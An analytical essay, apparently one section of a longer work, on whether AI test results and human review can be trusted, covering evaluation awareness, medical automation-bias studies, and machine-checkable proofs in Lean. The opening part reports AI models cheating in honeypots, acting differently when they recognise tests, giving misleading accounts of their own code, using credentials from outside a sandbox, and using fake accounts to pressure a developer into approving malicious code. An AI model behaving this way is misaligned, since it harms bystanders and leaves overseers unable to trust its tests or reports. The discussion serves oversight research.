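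A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 that the model didn't always put into words. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Such an increase could mean that a model notices tests more often, or only that it mentions them more.

Anthropic therefore also looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of the company's automated behaviour tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of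 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This comes closer to what an overseer needs, but awareness can influence a choice without reversing it. The score also doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

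A model's test results can be trusted even if it recognises every test, provided that it behaves the same way in real use. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave. Claude may point out that it seems to be in a test, but should "behave as if the consequences may be real".

One way to look for the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The test was a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

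| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 57% | 34% |
| With the extra line | 53% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 received the same plain statement and cheated almost as often as before, so telling a model about a test need not change its behaviour, but Fable 5.2 cheated much less often. With the extra line, Fable 5.2 cheats between seven and eight times less often than Fable 5.1, compared with 1.7 times less often without it. The newer model is better either way, but someone who ran only the version with the line would greatly overestimate the improvement.

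The experiment took a couple of days and used one honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The runs without the extra line were also tests, and Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of them as such, so 34% isn't necessarily its rate in real use.

Other observations by peralice support this. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of its runs looked so honest that peralice first suspected the automatic graders had flagged them by mistake, but Fable 5.2 had said its solutions used different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the real change is in how it handles recognisable traps.

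Researchers can also find the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with being in a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's behaviour became slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models. This is more direct evidence that awareness affects behaviour, because the task stays the same. But suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model represents with it, which could account for some of the change.

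Models can also change what they write when they know they are being monitored. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them about a monitor, according to 凤凰网. This finding concerns what the agents reveal and doesn't by itself show that they acted any worse.

Models can also make the opposite mistake of taking real life for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part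 of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

So a tester can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour. Believing it was being tested made Fable 5.2 cheat less, but Mythos 5 used the same belief to justify an attack. A tester also can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, which seems right, since in July the model reasoned this way about real people.

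### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

The July incident came soon after a fairly favourable assessment. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model as better behaved than other developers' models, but warned that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. After the July incident and others in cybersecurity evaluations became public, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, puts the risk at "low rather than very low".

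In November Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one of the tests. Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment that limits what an agent can reach). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

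The drop from 39% to 3.1% could mean that better training has made the model more likely to respect limits, or that it more often recognises a weakened sandbox as a trap. Anthropic and UK AISI had already disagreed in October about which of these explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum. In the honeypot experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the announcement. If recognising the sandbox had an equally large effect, the rate without recognition would be about 15%, still well below 39%. This estimate is very rough, because nobody knows whether the factor carries over from one test to the other.

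Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its risk rating on behaviour tests, experience with earlier models, knowledge of the training process and safeguards that should limit the damage if a model misbehaves. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also acknowledges that harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. In a detailed outside review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk remains low.

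UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about how much honeypots can show. Honeypots are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model misbehaves in one, its developers learn something it is capable of doing, but a model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test. Only a test that the model can't tell from real work would distinguish the two. OpenAI's replayed conversations come closer to this, because models recognise them as tests less often than they recognise standard evaluations.

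## Human review of single outputs

A good record and clean test results can't guarantee that a particular output is correct, so many institutions have a person review it before anyone acts on it. This helps only if the reviewer can tell which outputs to reject. A reviewer who catches some of a system's errors will also sometimes reject correct outputs.

Let a be the system's accuracy, r the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Let s be the chance that the reviewer replaces a wrong output with the right one. If each case has only one right answer, then

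accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a) × r × s.

Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × r × s is greater than a × f. For a yes-or-no question, s is 1, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. If the system answers such a question correctly 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so. A reviewer who improved an older system's results could therefore worsen those of a more accurate successor. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital may accept some extra false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

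### Meehl's rule and the broken leg

Long before AI, psychologists argued about whether group statistics apply to single cases. In the 1940s Gordon Allport objected to the reasoning that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the young man's own life would determine whether he reoffended.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' judgement with statistical rules, thought that the odds should guide even a single decision. He imagined someone who has to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one loaded chamber or one with five. The choice matters even though the person plays only once.

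Meehl also had evidence that the rules predicted better than the experts. In a 1928 parole study, psychiatrists were slightly better than a simple count of favourable factors at predicting which prisoners would succeed, but much worse at predicting which would fail. They also left many cases undecided. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock quotes Meehl's later tally of 136 such comparisons, of which at most 5% favoured the clinician.

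Meehl allowed one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor says the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would abandon the formula, because it doesn't account for a rare fact that settles the question.

People seem to treat too many cases as "broken legs", exceptions that justify overriding the formula. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, clinicians perform worse when they may override the formula, and formulas keep their advantage even when clinicians have extra information, such as impressions from an interview. Unlike a real broken leg, a feeling that a patient looks stronger than his score is neither easy to verify nor nearly decisive, and it may rest on facts that the score already includes.

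Meehl's formulas typically combined a few facts about a person, all of which the clinician also knew. A radiologist may know much that image-reading software was not given, so she could have more occasions to overrule it correctly.

### Radiologists with an AI that outperforms most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The study treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

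The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them significantly more accurate on average.

That average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist was confident that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same image.

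A hypothetical case shows why the second mistake matters. A faint shadow on an X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. The AI also reports 50% because of the same shadow. If its report is based on nothing else, the right estimate is still 50%. But if the radiologist counts the report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine a second time and arrives at 90%.

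Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They estimate that an ideal combination of the two would have an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so full automation would make no use of some of what radiologists know.

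Doctors using language models have shown a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without access to a model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

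Whether a reviewer's overrides help can also depend on which errors matter more. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The AI alone had a sensitivity and specificity of both 81.7%. With its help, the radiologists raised their specificity from 77.1% to 93%, but their sensitivity was only 47.6%. They avoided more false alarms but rejected many of the AI's correct warnings. Because the obstruction is an emergency, the missed cases probably matter more than the avoided false alarms.

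Despite these results, people and AI sometimes combine well. In MASAI, radiologists who used the software's scores found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that teams of people and AI rarely outperform both the people and the AI alone. The paper adds that this can be measured only after the right answers are known, so a team's record is also aggregate evidence.

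### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Real systems may err too rarely for a short study to measure this bias, so researchers plant errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

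| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. But the table compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had incorrect ones. It doesn't compare readings with and without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the AI was simulated, which makes the figures a poor estimate of how radiologists would perform with a real product.

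*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The very experienced readers' rate was 63% both times. Experience seems to protect against some wrong advice, though this result comes from only 30 readings in each condition.

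Training in AI use may not be enough protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

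The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the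 time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't.

Much of the agreement therefore came from cases that both the doctor and the assistant got wrong. Automation bias could explain the remaining 17-point gap, but the gap was not statistically significant. The assistant was useful overall, increasing the share of consultations with the correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without AI had no reference material, and one of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

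The 38.8% figure also means a doctor's agreement with the AI is weaker confirmation than it appears, as with the mammograms that were hard for both radiologists and software.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

If a reviewer could see why a system produced an output, she might notice when the reason was bad. This claim is a practical, testable version of the Explanation View.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the largest test here, by Jabbour and colleagues. In 2022 and 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model's predictions, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations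 highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73% without AI. Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and the confidence interval for this improvement ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Yet the explanations contained clear signs that something was wrong. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly did not act on these signs.

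Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding a map of the parts of the image that influenced the predictions raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Written explanations from language models look more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI, one saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, one saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the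 group that saw step-by-step reasoning was significantly more accurate than the group without AI, by 12.2 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their data support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, while those who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. A list of five may look complete and so discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis without any explanation followed a wrong one 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not help them reject errors any better than giving no explanation did.

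Some of the 12-point gain arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but the advantage was not significant on the cases where all versions of the model were equally right or equally wrong.

GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, and the formula for review helps explain why. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses and between 6% and 9% of right ones. The model was right 80% of the time, so they lost 5 to 7 points of accuracy by rejecting right answers and caught errors worth 14 points. To break even, they would have had to replace between a third and a little over half of the rejected errors with the right diagnosis. Evidently they replaced fewer, because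 it is easier to recognise that a diagnosis is wrong than to find the right one.

### Which reviewers benefit

A hospital may struggle to solve these problems by choosing its reviewers carefully. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment that Agarwal and colleagues describe. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain from AI help. On a scale where an error of 100 means complete confidence in the wrong answer, the effect of AI help ranged from 1.3 points worse for one radiologist to 1.4 points better for another. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

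Skill did not predict how much radiologists benefited from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain most. But a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without help. The relationship was no longer significant when the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements.

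By contrast, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that less experienced readers generally gain most from AI. In a Singapore study of mammogram reading, AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points for junior residents and 8.7 for senior residents, while consultants gained a non-significant 2 points (*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*). But a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, warns against comparing junior and senior readers because studies define "junior" differently and few include senior readers. Another meta-analysis, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement for either group. Who gains most probably depends on the task and the software. Average gains also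 don't measure how well readers resist wrong advice, which experienced readers did better in both of the planted-error experiments that compared them with less experienced readers.

In the data of Yu and colleagues, the AI's errors were a better predictor of how its help affected radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, its help reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 16.8 points. The second situation was about 475 times rarer, so it barely affects the average, but a patient in that situation would have been much better off with an unaided radiologist.

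Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to a particular AI system on realistic cases before deciding who should use it. This is more demanding than simply requiring a person to review every output, a rule based on the assumption that any qualified reviewer improves any system. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the expert panel approved of most of the tool's advice but fewer than a third of the clinical officers' responses to it.

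There are other reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone who is accountable to the patient or who can stop a malfunctioning system. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to override an output, and they can have that power without reassessing every case.

### Reviewing a system more capable than its reviewer

The clinicians in these experiments could have worked out most of the answers themselves. Reviewing is harder when a system outperforms its reviewer, partly because the reviewer sees so few errors. Someone who reads 20 outputs a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will see an error about once every 50 working days. She has little chance to learn what its errors look like, and every correct output gives her another reason to approve the next one quickly. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all the permission prompts they see.

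A manager can keep reviewers alert by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The manager can also count how many of them each reviewer catches. But people plant the kinds of errors they expect, and a very capable system may fail in ways nobody has thought of.

As developers fix obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will look right to a person. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's misleading accounts of its own code at first fooled peralice. A reviewer who read only such an account would have approved the work, and checking the account against the code takes much longer.

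There can also be too many outputs for people to review. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient. At that speed, one person would need about 23 years of full-time work to read a million outputs. Reviewers can read a random sample to estimate how often the system errs, but this doesn't tell them whether any particular unread output is right. If they read only the outputs flagged by an automated check or a low confidence score, they miss any errors in the rest. Formal proofs are an exception, because a machine can check every one.

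People can still find faults in the work of leading models, as Hong did with tasks from Epoch AI. METR's results suggest that people notice problems automated tests miss. Judging whether work is good enough requires knowing what it is for, and the people who asked for it often have more of that knowledge than the model.

A reviewer can also know a decisive fact without being as capable as the system. The engineer whose agent proposes to shut down thousands of processes may be a worse programmer than the agent, but if she knows that a colleague's experiment is running on those machines and must not stop, she has found a broken-leg case and should refuse. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that she should spend her time looking for such facts, since the radiologists' own information improved their diagnoses, but their attempts to combine their reading with the AI's did not.

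This advantage may shrink as companies give their models access to more records and messages. The engineer could also tell the agent about the experiment and ask for a new plan, which would combine her knowledge with the agent's skill. She would have to review the new plan too, but it would take the experiment into account.

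## Outputs that a machine can check

A human reviewer's accuracy at telling right outputs from wrong ones is itself an average. But for some tasks, such as factoring a large number, a short program can check whether an output is right, regardless of where it came from or how often the system has been right before.

### Program checkers

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's answers one at a time instead of proving that the whole program is correct. Their program checker takes a program P and one input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions, each with a small chance of error that the user can choose:

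- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer to x.
- If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If the program P is right on input x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also take less time than solving the problem would, since otherwise it could recompute the answer.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for checking matrix multiplication. Suppose a system claims that the product of two square matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal. In the example below, the correct product of A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8] is [19 22; 43 50], but the system answered [19 22; 43 51].

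| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half the possible vectors expose the error, and for any wrong product at least half do. If AB − C has a nonzero entry d in column j, then changing r's entry j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, in the row of that entry, by d. At most one of the two choices can therefore make the difference zero. With k independent vectors,

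P(accept, given that C is wrong) ≤ (1/2)^k.

Twenty rounds of the check bring the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product below one in a million. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for calculating the product the usual way.

The probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so it holds for whatever matrices A and B the user has, even if an adversary picked them or built a backdoor into the system. The method also makes small errors easy to detect. If one entry in a million is wrong, checking one random entry has a one in a million chance of detecting the error, while each round of Freivalds' check has a one in two chance.

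To estimate the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, a user still needs a rough idea of the system's accuracy, just as the positive predictive value of a medical test depends on how common the disease is. But accuracy matters very little when the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the system is right only 1% of the time and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a million, about one in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong.

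### Interactive proofs

Most answers are harder to check than a matrix product, and the checker may need help from whoever produced them. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier, an efficient algorithm that can ask questions and make random choices. Let F(x) be the right answer to x, and y the answer that the prover claims. Amit and colleagues define the verifier's two guarantees as follows:

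- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every x, convinces the verifier of F(x) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every prover, every x and every y other than F(x), the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. Some definitions also let the verifier occasionally reject a right answer.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that the networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the relabelled copy contains no clue, and the prover can only guess. After 23 rounds, a false claim survives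 with probability 2^-23, or about one in 8 million. This bound holds only if the prover does not learn the verifier's random choices in advance.

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. But the honest prover may need far more computing power than anyone has.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues apply this to Bob, the student whose language model has answered 42. They call a model Self-Proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. A model's Verifiability is the share of inputs, drawn from a given distribution, on which it succeeds.

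Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds for every input and every model, so even a weak model almost never gets a wrong answer accepted. A weak model does often fail to convince the verifier, because verifiability depends on the model and is only an average. When Bob's model fails this way, he knows that he doesn't have an answer he can rely on.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training small models, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 60 the answer is 4, and the proof is the pair 2 and −7, because

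2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4.

Anyone can check that 4 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 60 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be greater than 4. In this case the soundness error is zero.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
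| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The models are almost equally accurate, but they differ greatly in how many individual answers a user can rely on. A failed proof is weak evidence of an error. The second model left 39.7% of its answers unproved, and about 97% of those were right. Amit and colleagues advise a user whose answer fails the check to ask again or find a better model.

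These models learned a single task, and each new task would need its own training. Shu and colleagues tested general-purpose agents on 100 tasks, each with a verifier that accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^-23. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier on 62 tasks on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra on 41. On eight of the 40 tasks that needed several rounds of questions, Sol found the right method but still failed, so knowing why a claim is true isn't always enough to prove it in the required form. Because every claim in the benchmark is true, the results measure only how often the agents can prove true claims, and the protection against false ones comes from the mathematics.

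A developer can also use interactive proofs to certify a model's average performance. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops protocols for proving statistical claims about a model, such as an evaluation result. These could stop a developer from overstating a score, but a user deciding whether to trust a single output would still have only that score to rely on.

### What a checked mathematics paper establishes

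Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in the programming language Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms. This procedure is an interactive proof with one message and no randomness.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this normal for research at this level.

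Someone reading one of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code has to check the argument or judge the paper by a reference class, such as the model's other unchecked papers. Three withdrawals in a day are a poor estimate of the error rate in that class, because specialists could hardly have read 400 papers by then. The three withdrawals also had a single cause, so errors in papers that build on one another are not independent.

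If a paper includes Lean code, the reader can ignore the model's track record, but only after answering some questions about the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the four that Xena recommends: whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

A person has to read the formal statement because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes it, not that it is the intended theorem. Xena gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation a^n + b^n = c^n for n ≥ 3. The version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it exists. A formal statement whose assumptions accidentally contradict each other is more dangerous, because it is trivially true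 and the kernel will accept a proof of it even though the result is worthless.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, the release includes a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who didn't look closely would have wrongly thought the main theorem had been machine-checked.

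Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable, because most mistakes in such a detailed list of groups would make the theorem false and so unprovable, but the proof's existence is weaker evidence than a careful reading would be.

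Even if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the machine check confirms only the theorem, not the paper's argument for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may replace it with a valid one without saying so. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to use the theorem, but one who wants to reuse the method still has to check the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so AI translation can't always replace that check.

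Compiling the code can be difficult too. Anthropic's formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package site Reservoir, checks a submitted proof against a trusted file containing the statement and against a list of permitted axioms.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple number sequence. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug within an hour of the report.

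Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs, so another kernel uses the same method but is written in a different programming language. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Breitner, who created con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

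Mismatched statements seem to be a more common problem than faulty kernels. Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

The share of unchecked papers may fall quickly. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now use frontier models to verify their own papers, and OpenAI plans to add more Lean code to its release.

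### Claims without a formal statement

Most medical and practical claims have no equivalent of a Lean statement. A program can check that a chemotherapy dose follows from a formula and the patient's measurements, but not that the formula suits this patient. No proof can establish from a mammogram alone that a woman has no cancer, because the image doesn't determine the answer. A program can check that no process on an agent's shutdown list belongs to another team, provided the ownership records are right, but that doesn't show whether anyone still needs those processes.

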